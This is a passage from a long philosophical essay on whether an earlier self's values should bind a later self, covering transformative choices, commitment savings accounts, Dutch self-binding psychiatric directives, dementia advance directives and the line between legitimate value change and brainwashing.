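Aneri could give police work a score of 12 because she had a fair idea of what she would be like. People facing larger changes may not have one. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory suits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. In an earlier essay, *Opting*, she uses "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them, and contrasts it with converting and drifting. Helen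 mostly drifted, since she never sat down to decide whether to become a different sort of woman.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person's values and she can't know beforehand what it will be like. Her best-known example is having a first child. According to a 2021 Oxford University Press blog post, Paul argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such a choice, given certain common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory. Part of the problem is that the choice requires putting a number on the outcome, and a childless woman can't reliably judge how much she would value being a parent by imagining it, because she hasn't experienced it.

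A defender of the weighted sum can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the woman asks other parents and concludes that there is a 70 percent chance that her later self would give parenthood 15 and a 30 percent chance that she would give it 5. The average is 12, and she can use that number as Aneri did. Paul worries that the woman would then be relying on what happened to other people rather than on her own sense of what her life would be like. Because the decision is so personal, she may feel that she hasn't made it herself.

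This objection seems too strong if it means that other people's experience shouldn't count, since a woman who ignored that experience would only be guessing. A more serious limitation is that she can use the averages to predict how satisfied she is likely to be, but not to judge whether she has reason to please the self who will be satisfied. A survey of members of Helen's community might also have produced an average of 12.

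### Whether one would regret it

Bratman advises sticking to a plan if one would later regret abandoning it, which gives the later self's opinion a different role. Suppose a man resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. He knows that at the party he will think it a good idea to have several, and that he would regret it the next day. Most people think he should keep his resolution.

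This case resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich stranger will pay a man a fortune tomorrow if the man decides today to drink a disgusting toxin the day after. The payment depends only on his decision, so he can keep the money even if he never drinks. If he manages to decide and collects the money, his plan is then his only reason to drink. In both cases an earlier decision conflicts with what the man thinks best when the time comes, yet hardly anyone believes he should drink the toxin.

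Bratman explains the difference by looking at a still later time. The man who keeps to one drink won't regret it the next day, whereas the man who drinks the toxin will. A plan usually covers some of this later time, so someone who plans to resist temptation is also planning for the next morning, when he will look back at what he did.

In his later work, Bratman connects this condition to governing one's own life over time. A person governs herself at a given moment if she acts on what she then cares about and those concerns are reasonably coherent. To govern herself over time, she also needs plans that link her actions at different dates. Bratman likens this to several people acting together, such as generations of builders working on one cathedral. Ulysses tied to the mast manages himself but doesn't govern himself over time, because he has made it impossible to govern himself while the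 Sirens sing.

At the party, then, the man seems to act against what he now thinks best if he sticks to one drink, but he breaks the link with his plan if he has several. Bratman answers that the man may also care about governing his own life over time. If he cares enough, this concern can change what he thinks best at the party, and he can keep his resolution without acting against his own judgment. The concern will not always be strong enough to outweigh his others.

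The concern also gives people a reason not to keep switching between options they can't rank. Bratman borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he chooses his mother, then the Free French, then his mother again, he might have a decent reason each time and still fail to govern his life.

The Russian's case is different. Suppose he leaves the document alone, loses the land and looks back at sixty. If his ideals were only dormant and have returned, he will be glad he stuck to the plan, and his middle-aged request will look much like wanting another drink. If they have gone for good, he will probably regret sticking to it. The condition then gives no support to the plan and in effect favors his later values, because it depends on whether he will regret keeping his word to himself, not on whether he should.

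### "I'll be glad I did it"

Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) considers the opposite of regret, being glad later about a choice. One evening, Harman couldn't decide whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. But she also considers a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that she should get pregnant.

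An obvious objection is that if the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. The same reasoning supports both choices, so it can't show which one she should make. Harman agrees but thinks there is more to explain. She denies that both choices are reasonable just because the girl will be glad either way, since having a baby at fourteen would make the girl's life go much worse, and the girl can see that.

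Harman doesn't think the mother is wrong to be glad, either. Parfit, who discusses a similar girl, also says that if she loves her child, it need not be irrational for her to have no regrets. The mother may even admit that things would have gone better if she had waited. But she would then have had a different child, and she loves this one. Her preference is reasonable because of an attachment she didn't have at fourteen, so it would not have been reasonable then.

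According to Harman, the bad reasoning relies roughly on the principle that if a person can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be no worse at judging the facts or what is valuable, she should prefer it now. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and whom a person loves does not change the truth about what happened. But it can change what she reasonably prefers, so being glad later is only a sign that one should do something, and sometimes a misleading one. In the case of the paper, it is a good sign because the same fact, that working would be better, explains both why Harman should work and why she will be glad.

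She lists several things that spoil the inference:

- The later gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would come from misleading evidence.
- It would come from love of a particular person.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

A drug that made someone happy with terrible choices is an example of the first. Harman also discusses parents who decide not to cure their baby's deafness and are later glad, though she admits her view of what they should have done is controversial.

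Comparing how glad the later selves would be doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent, but if she has a fifth, she will adore the child and find it unbearable to think of life without it. This also causes a problem for the weighted sum if the scores measure how strongly each self prefers what it has. Suppose stopping at four scores 8 with both selves, while having a fifth child scores 2 with the present Mary and 14 with the later one. Having the fifth child then gets the higher total whenever the later self has more than half the weight.

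Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is closest to the case of the Russian. A woman doesn't mind being a bit lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. She expects that the army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and that she would come to value these traits. Harman thinks she can't conclude from this that she should join. That seems right, but Harman's explanation works better for the young mother. The fourteen-year-old and the mother she becomes can agree that waiting would have been better, whereas the civilian and the soldier she becomes may disagree about what is better, because only the soldier values respect for authority. Harman's argument shows that the soldier's satisfaction doesn't settle whether she should join, but it doesn't explain what would settle it.

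### Comparing the two points of view

The philosopher Charles Taylor suggests comparing the two outlooks directly. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he describes practical reasoning as "a reasoning in transitions". Its aim is to show that moving from one view to another is an improvement, rather than to prove from a neutral position that a view is correct. The move might be an improvement because the person resolves a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something she had been ignoring.

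In a related essay, *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor gives the example of Joe, who resents Anne and so isn't sure whether he loves her. He has vaguely assumed that people can't resent someone they love. Once he realises that they can, he sees that he does love her. He has a reason to trust his new view over the old one, because he reached it by correcting a mistake and would have to become confused again to go back.

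The later self has the advantage if he can explain where the earlier self went wrong and the earlier self can't do the same in return. Approving of the change isn't enough. Suppose the man who gave up his racism says he used to fear people he had never met and took his father's word for what they were like. He can point to specific beliefs he held and explain how he found out they were false. His earlier self would probably say that soft-hearted friends had talked him into it, but that wouldn't explain why the things he found out were true. This is a reason to side with the later self, even though the earlier one would have rejected the change.

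The comparison can also go against the later self. If Gandhi takes enough pills, he may say he used to be squeamish, but he can't name anything he has learned or any confusion he has cleared up. The original Gandhi can fully explain the change by pointing to the pills.

The Russian is a harder case, because each self can explain why the other disagrees with him. At fifty, he says that he was a naive young man who had never run an estate and wanted to impress his friends. He has since watched the peasants on a neighbour's land receive their plots and lose them to moneylenders within five years. But before any of this happened, the young man predicted that he would change his mind because he had grown comfortable, and that he would call the change wisdom.

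His wife could test the older man's explanation by correcting the alleged mistake. She could offer to revoke the document if he puts the land in a trust that lets the peasants farm it but not sell or mortgage it. If he agrees, he still has his old ideal and has only changed his mind about the means. If he refuses, the moneylenders explain at most part of his change.

She can test the young man's explanation too. If her husband's sister shared his politics, inherited nothing and has become just as sceptical about giving land away, comfort is a poor explanation of why he changed. It is a good explanation if every friend who inherited an estate lost his ideals within a year and none of his other friends did. She may well find that both explanations are partly true, and that he has learned something about moneylenders and also grown attached to his comforts.

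These tests help when the two selves disagree about something that one of them can get wrong. Suppose the older man still accepts everything his younger self believed about the peasants, and nobody has misled him, but he now thinks that handing on what his grandparents built matters more than justice to strangers. He thinks his younger self was blind to family, and his younger self would think he has become blind to justice, but neither can point to a confusion that the other would recognise. Taylor's comparison then favours neither of them. It also doesn't help Aneri choose a career, since she isn't making a mistake now and wouldn't be making one if she came to value conformity more.

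## What happens when people bind their later selves?

The Russian's wife has to decide for herself which of her husband's wishes to obey. Bankers, psychiatrists and judges deal with similar requests, and some of them have rules for doing so. But in most of their cases, unlike hers, the person's values may not have changed. Someone who spends money she meant to save may have lost her self-control for an afternoon, and a patient who refuses medicine during a psychosis may be badly confused. What works in these cases may therefore not work for the Russian.

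### Savings accounts with a lock

Savers are the simplest case, because their values need not change. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a locked savings account at a bank in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it. They got nothing else in return for the restriction. Of 710 randomly chosen customers who were offered the account, 202 (28 percent) opened one. A year later, the average balance of all the customers offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points relative to the control group, even though most of them had turned it down.

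In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered Filipino customers a savings account in which they agreed to make regular deposits and chose the penalty they would pay if they stopped. The average effect on bank savings was large, but 55 percent of the people who opened an account defaulted and lost the penalty. John's explanation is that many of them knew they would be tempted but underestimated how much, so they chose penalties too low to keep them saving.

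A penalty set too low can be worse than none. Suppose a woman would pay up to 300 pesos to get out of her remaining deposits when money is tight. She will keep saving if the penalty is 400 pesos, and never pay it, but if it is only 200, she will stop saving and lose the 200 as well. Like Gandhi, these customers had to guess how strong the temptation would be.

People sometimes default on a savings commitment for reasons other than a failure of self-control. One customer may stop saving to buy a television and another to pay for her son's operation, and the bank's records will look the same. Both may still value saving as much as they did when they signed.

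### Consenting in advance to treatment one will refuse

People with an episodic mental illness can have much more to lose. In a manic episode, for example, a woman may stop sleeping, spend everything she has and refuse treatment, then recover to find that her job is gone. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to treat her in a future crisis even if she refuses. The Netherlands introduced rules for such directives in 2008 and revised them in 2020. It is one of the very few countries to have any (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Germany still had none in 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

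A draft Dutch bill would set out a shorter procedure for acting on a directive. Consultation on the bill began in March 2025, according to the Dutch mental health organisation MIND (2025). The bill's explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting*, describes the steps.

Suppose Marijke has had several manic episodes. While she is well, she can ask to draw up a directive if she is competent to do so, meaning that she can foresee its consequences. She describes the circumstances in which doctors may treat her against her will, the kinds of treatment they may use and how long they may continue. A care plan goes with the directive. Relatives or an independent patients' adviser can help her write it.

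If Marijke later shows the signs she described, the clinician responsible for her care will usually notice first, and also has to check that she meets the ordinary legal criteria for compulsory care. The institution's medical director then decides whether to apply for authorisation, and an independent psychiatrist examines her and judges whether the circumstances in the directive have arisen. If they have, the public prosecutor takes the case to a judge, who should rule within three working days. Otherwise, the doctors have to use the ordinary procedure or an emergency one.

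Neither the medical director nor the prosecutor may depart from what Marijke agreed to. If the psychiatrist thinks she needs different treatment, he has to say so, and the doctors may have to start an ordinary application instead.

Marijke can change or withdraw her directive before a crisis. Resisting treatment during a crisis doesn't cancel it if she can't reasonably weigh her own interests at the time. Nauta and Meynen explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that Dutch law generally respects a competent patient's refusal unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. The earlier Marijke therefore has authority over the later one mainly while the later one can't judge for herself. By the same rule, the Russian would get his land back, because he is of sound mind at fifty.

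### Who wants a directive, and why

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of patients' views. The charity Bipolar UK circulated a questionnaire in late 2017, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question was whether it is a good idea for people to have their advance plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Seventy-seven percent answered yes, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent answered no.

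Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave. In this smaller group, 82 percent were in favour, a higher share than in the full group, mainly because undecided people were much less likely to give reasons.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I'm unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking is valid when I'm unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
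| Practical benefits, such as a lower risk of suicide | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with writing a directive or carrying it out | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter of self-binding directives described coming out of episodes extremely grateful not to have died by suicide. In the next episode the suicidal thoughts return, and this person is convinced that they are true desires. A directive lets someone like this record what they want while they are well, because the illness will later make that state of mind hard to remember or believe.

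Most opponents had practical worries. They might change their minds while well and forget to update the document, or the crisis might not be the one they had planned for. Others thought that people keep the right to make decisions while ill, including bad ones. One person feared a controlling family and a commitment that lasted forever.

One objection came from someone who enjoys being manic. This person is happy and productive in that state, makes important changes that would be impossible in hospital, and behaves far more destructively when depressed. But a psychiatrist would probably want the directive to cover mania too. The two may disagree about what is worth having as well as about the risks. The illness may also change what some people care about during an episode.

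Most respondents, whichever side they took, seemed to assume that doctors would act on a directive only once illness had impaired the person's ability to decide. Gergel and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' models, including one that would apply a directive even to a competent patient and one that would put a person's long-term values above those she holds when unwell. Marijke might welcome help when she can't think clearly but be appalled by either model. The 77 percent is therefore evidence that people support overriding distorted judgment, but very little evidence that they support binding someone whose values have changed.

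The survey may not represent patients in general, either. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the charity's mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting both patients and carers, and those who explained their answers were mostly well-educated white British women. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But support was also high among people who had experienced compulsion. Calculated from the published counts, 85 percent of those who had been formally detained were in favour, compared with 80 percent of the rest.

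### Directives in use

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed people with direct experience of binding directives: seven Dutch patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient valued being able to get help early because they never became dangerous enough for an ordinary admission. A psychologist described a woman who had asked for medication as soon as possible because waiting could double the length of her stay and recovery. The policy expert said that for some people having the directive was enough, since it gave them the peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily.

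Several failures also came up in the interviews. One woman's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it until a week later. Another patient had asked for a drug that doctors normally use to treat the side effects of antipsychotics, not psychosis. The doctors didn't give it to him, and he took this as a broken promise.

Triggers can also be hard to apply. One directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and its author admitted that it was hard to tell where normal excitement ended and mania began. Another patient's sister phoned staff to warn that things were going badly. They replied that they had seen nothing wrong the day before, but within weeks it was clear that she was right. A clearer trigger would have made her warning harder to dismiss, but a patient who has to name exact signs in advance may leave out the ones that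 matter next time.

The legal checks take time too. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which the patient, the staff and the court all agreed that treatment had to start at once, but authorisation didn't arrive within three days. Van Melle and colleagues would let a trusted person and the treating psychiatrist apply together, with a judge hearing the patient and deciding within 24 hours. The draft bill would instead allow temporary compulsory care before the judge rules. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) had warned that too many detailed rules could make patients less powerful. Each rule is understandable, since a patient who fears that doctors will act too soon will want somebody to check.

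The bill also leaves unclear how early doctors could act. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues that a directive allowed treatment before his patient met the usual criterion of serious harm. But the *Memorie van toelichting* requires the clinician to check the ordinary criteria as well as the patient's own. If the clinician has to apply both sets strictly, Marijke may get a faster procedure, but her treatment may not start much earlier.

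Few Dutch patients have a directive, partly because many professionals know little about directives and some psychiatrists think they are a lot of work for an uncertain result. Formal planning is also uncommon in Britain. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar*, a systematic review, cites two surveys in which 11 and 17 percent of people with bipolar disorder had formally requested particular treatments in advance, and 10 and 6 percent had formally refused some. Many people who like the idea of planning for a crisis evidently never make a plan.

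The people in the Dutch study were likely to think well of directives, because they had chosen to write them or help with them. Their opinions were much the same as those of people who had only imagined using one, such as the German patients, relatives and professionals interviewed for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022). The project reported by Ruhr University Bochum concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. But it based this on a review of arguments and interviews, which can't establish whether people with directives do better than similar people without them.

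The nearest thing to such a test is a French trial of ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which don't ask doctors to override a refusal. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues studied 394 people, half of whom could write a directive with help from someone who had also experienced mental illness (*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, 2022). Over the following year, 27 percent of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the others. This is encouraging, but the helpers may have made as much difference as the documents. Nauta and Meynen report that compulsory care in the Netherlands has not fallen since the new law took effect, although so few people there have self-binding directives that these could hardly have changed the total.

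### Do patients come round?

Doctors sometimes defend compulsory treatment by predicting that the patient will be grateful. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their treatment was justified, though a substantial proportion can be less than half. For *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009), Stefan Priebe and colleagues interviewed 778 people in England within a week of a compulsory admission, and about half of them again a year later. Of those interviewed again, 40 percent thought the admission had been justified.

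The missing half of the patients could change this figure a great deal. Those known to have approved make up only about a fifth of the original 778. If everyone who dropped out also approved, the total would be about 70 percent. Patients who felt badly treated may have avoided the researchers, but so may patients who had recovered and wanted to forget the experience.

A larger study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months* (2010), covered eleven European countries. Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 people soon after admission and 1,613 of them three months later. The share who thought the admission had been right ranged across countries from 39 to 71 percent after one month and from 46 to 86 percent after three. Some patients may have recovered enough to see that they had needed help, while others may just have got used to what had happened.

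These patients had not asked in advance for compulsory treatment. Marijke might be more grateful than they were, because the doctors did as she asked. She might also be angrier if the doctors had her directive and ignored half of it.

### Asked with the current off

Doctors can occasionally ask a patient's opinion when the patient is not in the mental state that worries them. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in an article whose title translates as *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a 62-year-old Dutchman with severe Parkinson's disease. Electrical stimulation through electrodes in his brain helped him move, but it also made him manic, and medication didn't relieve the mania. When the doctors switched off the stimulation, the mania went away, but he was bedridden.

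He could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off or in a psychiatric hospital with it on. The doctors thought he was competent to decide only with it off, so they asked him then. He chose the psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on.

As in the reversible trial described earlier, this avoided the danger of self-ratification, because the man wasn't manic when he made the choice. But he wasn't a neutral judge with the current off. He couldn't get out of bed, and this may have filled his thoughts as pain filled Ahab's. His choice also doesn't show that he approved of whatever he cared about when manic. He may have put up with the mania so that he could move.

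If the patient had chosen the nursing home, he might have rejected that choice when manic, but with the current off he would no longer have been manic. The doctors had to choose which state to ask him in, and his answer could then keep him in that state or take him out of it. They had good reason to ask him when he was not manic, since mania impairs judgment. If the current had only made him care less about his family and more about painting, deciding when to ask him would have been much harder.

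### When the earlier person can't come back

Nobody can reverse a patient's dementia to ask her what she thinks. Dutch self-binding directives don't cover dementia, because a separate law governs compulsory care for people who have it, as Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* explains. People can still write down in advance how they want to be treated, but philosophers disagree about how much authority such instructions have.

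In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems thoroughly happy. He supposes that when she was well, she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has another illness that doctors could easily cure. Dworkin thinks her earlier decision should stand.

Franklin-Hall sets out the theory behind this. Dworkin distinguishes people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests", which concern what makes a life genuinely better, such as achievements, relationships and living up to ideals. A person's convictions help determine her critical interests, because on Dworkin's view nothing can improve her life in this way unless she endorses it at some level. Normally her current convictions count. But once she has lost all sense of her life as a whole,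 she has no current convictions about it, so others should follow her earlier ones.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that patients' interests depend on what they are capable of now. Dignity and privacy may matter to a competent adult, but she thinks it is nonsense to claim that they affect the well-being of many people with severe mental impairment. On her view, Margo's former horror of dependence is no reason to let her die when she is now cheerful.

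Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that former values can count but thinks Dworkin consults them too soon. In her view, a person still has values if she can say what is good about something and recognises that she could be wrong, even if she has no theory of her whole life. Jaworska later required only the ability to care about something, meaning to have a strong and lasting emotional concern for it. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease would pass this test, and she would treat them like anybody else whose values have changed.

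Franklin-Hall applies these views to a less drastic case. Ms Bell has fairly advanced dementia and is happily giving away heirlooms that she had always meant to keep in the family. Because she still cares about making other people happy, Jaworska would defer to her present outlook. Franklin-Hall finds it odd that former values should count for nothing until a person falls below some threshold and then suddenly count. He proposes considering each value separately. If Ms Bell can still understand why the heirlooms used to matter to her, and now prefers to give them away, she has revised her values. If she can't, her old view remains her last real judgment about them and still bears on what is good for her, even though she has other values now.

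This comes closer to reflective endorsement than the alternatives, because it depends on whether Ms Bell could reflect on what she is giving up. It can be hard to apply. Ms Bell usually makes a joke and changes the subject when her daughter reminds her how much the heirlooms used to mean to her. She may have forgotten, or she may be tired of the conversation. Even if she has forgotten, her pleasure in giving still counts for something, and Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to say what her daughter should do all things considered.

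He sets aside decisions about life and death. Dutch courts faced such a decision after a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia in 2016. She had asked in writing for euthanasia, but a later version of her request referred to a time when she herself thought she was ready. In the nursing home she sometimes spoke of wanting to die and sometimes said it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she tried to get up during the procedure, relatives held her down.

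A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that outcome and ruled that doctors who meet the other legal requirements may follow a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer confirm it because of advanced dementia. Quebec has accepted advance requests for assisted dying since October 2024.

The woman seems at first to have wanted to choose the moment of her death herself, which her illness eventually made impossible. When she later tried to get up, she may have been expressing a wish to live, or only fright at what somebody was doing to her arm. The case is therefore not a simple conflict between an earlier self who wanted to die and a later one who wanted to live. If she couldn't form a competent wish, her resistance couldn't legally cancel her earlier request, but she may still have had something to lose.

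### Which self should the law support?

In his 1982 lectures, Schelling noted that American law mostly avoids favoring one of a person's selves over another. Nobody can write a will that she can't later change. Someone who wants to force himself to learn discipline can join the army, which may hold him to his contract, but it does so for its own interests, not to side with the self who enlisted. A promise to oneself, which Schelling calls a vow, has no legal force. Suicide is an exception. If a person wants to die at night and is relieved to be alive at noon, the law favors the self who wants to live.

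One solution is to support the authentic self, if anyone can identify it. Schelling cites Elster's suggestion that the authentic self is typically the one who plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode. This test works for Marijke, who writes her directive calmly and doesn't plan her mania. It doesn't work for the Russian, because at fifty he can plan as carefully as he did at twenty-five. Even the respondent who enjoys mania could write a careful plan for keeping psychiatrists away.

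Schelling suspects that looking for the authentic self is a mistake. Both selves can be authentic, like conjoined twins who share a life but not their pain. The problem is then to treat both fairly, and outsiders are poor judges of that because they have interests too. He admits that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, and that he likes the people around him to be sober and punctual. Quiet patients are similarly convenient for the staff of a ward. The staff may still be right to medicate a patient, but their interest is a reason to want the decision judged by someone who doesn't work on the ward.

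He also worries about pressure on the earlier self. A Los Angeles judge once offered a woman probation for welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. If directives became common, a husband might make one a condition of staying married, or an employer might ask to see it. The independent adviser and the check on competence would give Marijke some protection, but they might not help if she knew what she was signing and couldn't afford to lose her job.

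Schelling stopped short of recommending that the law enforce vows. He favoured cautious experiments and thought it might take generations to find a reasonable approach. The Dutch rules are one such experiment, but they rely on a test of competence, so they avoid his hardest cases and offer little help when both selves are competent.

Later thanks may not supply what is missing, as Schelling shows by extending the story of Ahab. Suppose Ahab has survived the burning of one leg and thanked the men who held him, and they then tell him that the other leg is infected. He may want to take back his thanks so that they don't burn that one too. If he does, it is hard to know whether to believe what he said when the pain was over or what he said when more was coming.

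A treatment that alters the mind may also produce the gratitude directly. Suppose a hospital has two drugs for patients who believe that their neighbours are poisoning them. One drug cures the delusion, and the patients are grateful because they see that they were wrong. The other leaves them as convinced as ever but makes them so placid that they thank the staff for everything. If researchers asked only whether the treatment had been right, both drugs could receive equal approval. To tell the drugs apart, they would also have to ask whether the patients still believed their neighbours were poisoning them.

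## How can an acceptable change be told from brainwashing?

A drug that makes patients placid can also make them grateful for it, so a person's approval afterwards doesn't show that a change in her values was acceptable. Several philosophers have instead tried to judge whether a change was acceptable by how it came about.

### Why approval afterwards is cheap

Joe Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve to be worth much. Spelled out, his reasoning is roughly this:

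1. A process leaves an agent with new values.
2. Judged by those values, it is good that the agent now acts on them.
3. Without the process, the agent would not be acting on them.
4. So, by the new values, the agent has a reason to approve of the process.

This standard applies in the same way whether the process was a year of careful reading or a course of electric shocks. Carlsmith adds that anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her believe that the brainwashing had shown her what really matters.

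People are sometimes glad to hold a value but disapprove of how they came to hold it. If a teacher tricks a girl into valuing honesty, she may later be glad to be honest and still condemn the trick. But a competent brainwasher would make sure that the victim approved of the method as well as the result.

Later approval is therefore weak evidence, although later disapproval can be stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 percent of people whose values change through honest reflection approve afterwards, and that 95 percent of brainwashed people do too. An observer who thinks the two explanations equally likely, and then hears that a woman approves, should raise the chance that she reflected honestly from 50 percent to only 51. If she disapproves, the chance that somebody brainwashed her rises to 71 percent. (Harman's young mother shows that later gladness can mislead even when nobody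 has tampered with anyone.)

Two of Carlsmith's cases are harder than the paperclip case because neither has an obvious wrongdoer. In one, a woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns readers into egoists and would do the same to her. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If she reads it, she will believe it showed her a better way to live. In the other, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard that bliss as the highest good. The machine gives their brains strong reward signals, but so do travel, good food and falling in love. A man who cares more about other things than about pleasure has to decide whether the machine would make him an addict or show him what he has been missing.

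They both already know what their later selves would say, so hearing it wouldn't help. They could refuse as a precaution, but a racist who learned that a novel would make him tolerant could refuse to read it for the same reason, and the altruist would hardly want him to.

The novel may be the easier case to judge. If the new egoist can say what she learned from it, her friends can check whether it is true and whether she had overlooked it. The man who comes out of the machine can only report how good it felt, though people who have fallen in love often can't say much more than that.

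### The fox and the grapes

Even when nobody has brainwashed a person, their new values can lead them to endorse the change that produced those values. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In the usual telling, this is a false belief, which tasting one grape would correct. The case is more troubling if his tastes have changed, so that he wouldn't enjoy the grapes even if he got them. Philosophers call his new taste an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to the options available.

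In *Sour Grapes*, Elster says that a blind drive makes the fox stop wanting the grapes he can't reach, "behind his back". A Buddhist may also give up wanting what he can't have, but he does so deliberately. Changes like the fox's are a problem for anyone who judges how well people are doing by whether they get what they want. If people's wants adapt without limit, whatever anybody does to them will satisfy them, so by this standard a farmer who fenced off the vineyard would not harm the fox.

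People often change what they want to fit the options they have, and this is often sensible. Nadia wanted to be a surgeon until she developed a tremor in her hands. She went into pathology instead and now loves it. Leo was turned down by law school and now says he never wanted to be a lawyer, because lawyers care only about money. If someone pointed out to Nadia that she prefers pathology because of her tremor, she would agree and think no less of pathology. If Leo noticed that his contempt for lawyers began in the week he was rejected, he might be embarrassed and drop it.

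The philosopher Donald Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones in roughly this way. He holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects on it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, adds that she has to consider both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. The paper replies to Ben Colburn, who thinks a preference is defective if it comes from a covert influence, one that the person is necessarily unaware of. Colburn discusses someone who learns the real cause of her preference for ice cream and keeps the preference anyway. Bruckner suspects that Colburn confuses what caused the preference with what would justify it.

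Bruckner's test works well for Nadia, who has seen both surgery and pathology and can compare them. It works less well for a woman whose family kept her out of school and who says that school is not for people like her. She can sincerely reflect on this view and still endorse it, because she can judge it only by the ideas her family left her with. Requiring her to know everything relevant would be too strict, since Nadia doesn't either.

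### Three ways to fall in love with jazz

Ammann proposes judging how a value change came about separately from the values it produced. She calls the change legitimate if the process was acceptable. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a fair election can make a government legitimate even if it then passes bad laws. Her three examples all end in a harmless love of jazz, so any moral difference between them has to lie in how that love developed.

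Daniel falls asleep at a concert with a friend who loves jazz, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, struggles at first, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make every member love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing Finley videos about it, and becomes obsessed with it within a few weeks.

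According to Ammann, Daniel determined the change himself, and he could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point. Elsa may have chosen to go to the first meetings, but the cult then exploited her psychology until she could no longer direct the change. Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody used force, but Finley never set out to learn anything, and the algorithm served the company's interests more than Finley's. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to stop and think.

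The ability to stop is harder to assess than it sounds. After a month, Daniel already likes jazz and has less wish to stop than he had at the start. The same is true of Elsa. They differ in what would have happened if the change had not worked. If Daniel had found after six weeks that jazz did nothing for him, he would have gone back to his old records, whereas the cult would have responded to the same result in Elsa by giving her more drugs.

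It therefore helps to ask whether the process would have stopped if it had given the person nothing they thought worth having. Finley's interest in jazz seems to pass this test, because the algorithm would have recommended something else, such as cookery, if Finley hadn't clicked on jazz. But it would have kept changing the subject until Finley clicked, so Finley may have been much less free to avoid an obsession than to reject jazz.

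### Acting on an inkling

Daniel is what Callard calls an aspirant. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, she argues that nobody can acquire a value just by endorsing it. For example, a woman might value her family, fairness and her own good looks. She can ask whether good looks are worth valuing, but if she still values them, her answer will be biased. She can set them aside and ask what somebody who valued only family and fairness should think, but she is not that person. Or she can ask how well caring about her looks fits with her other values. She may conclude that she ought to stop caring about them, but she will still care about them at that point.

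So reflective endorsement may be a good test of a new value, but it can't be its source. Callard then adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values the person already had, she has only worked out what she was committed to. If it doesn't follow, it seems to have just happened to her. Either way, she hasn't made herself into someone with new values.

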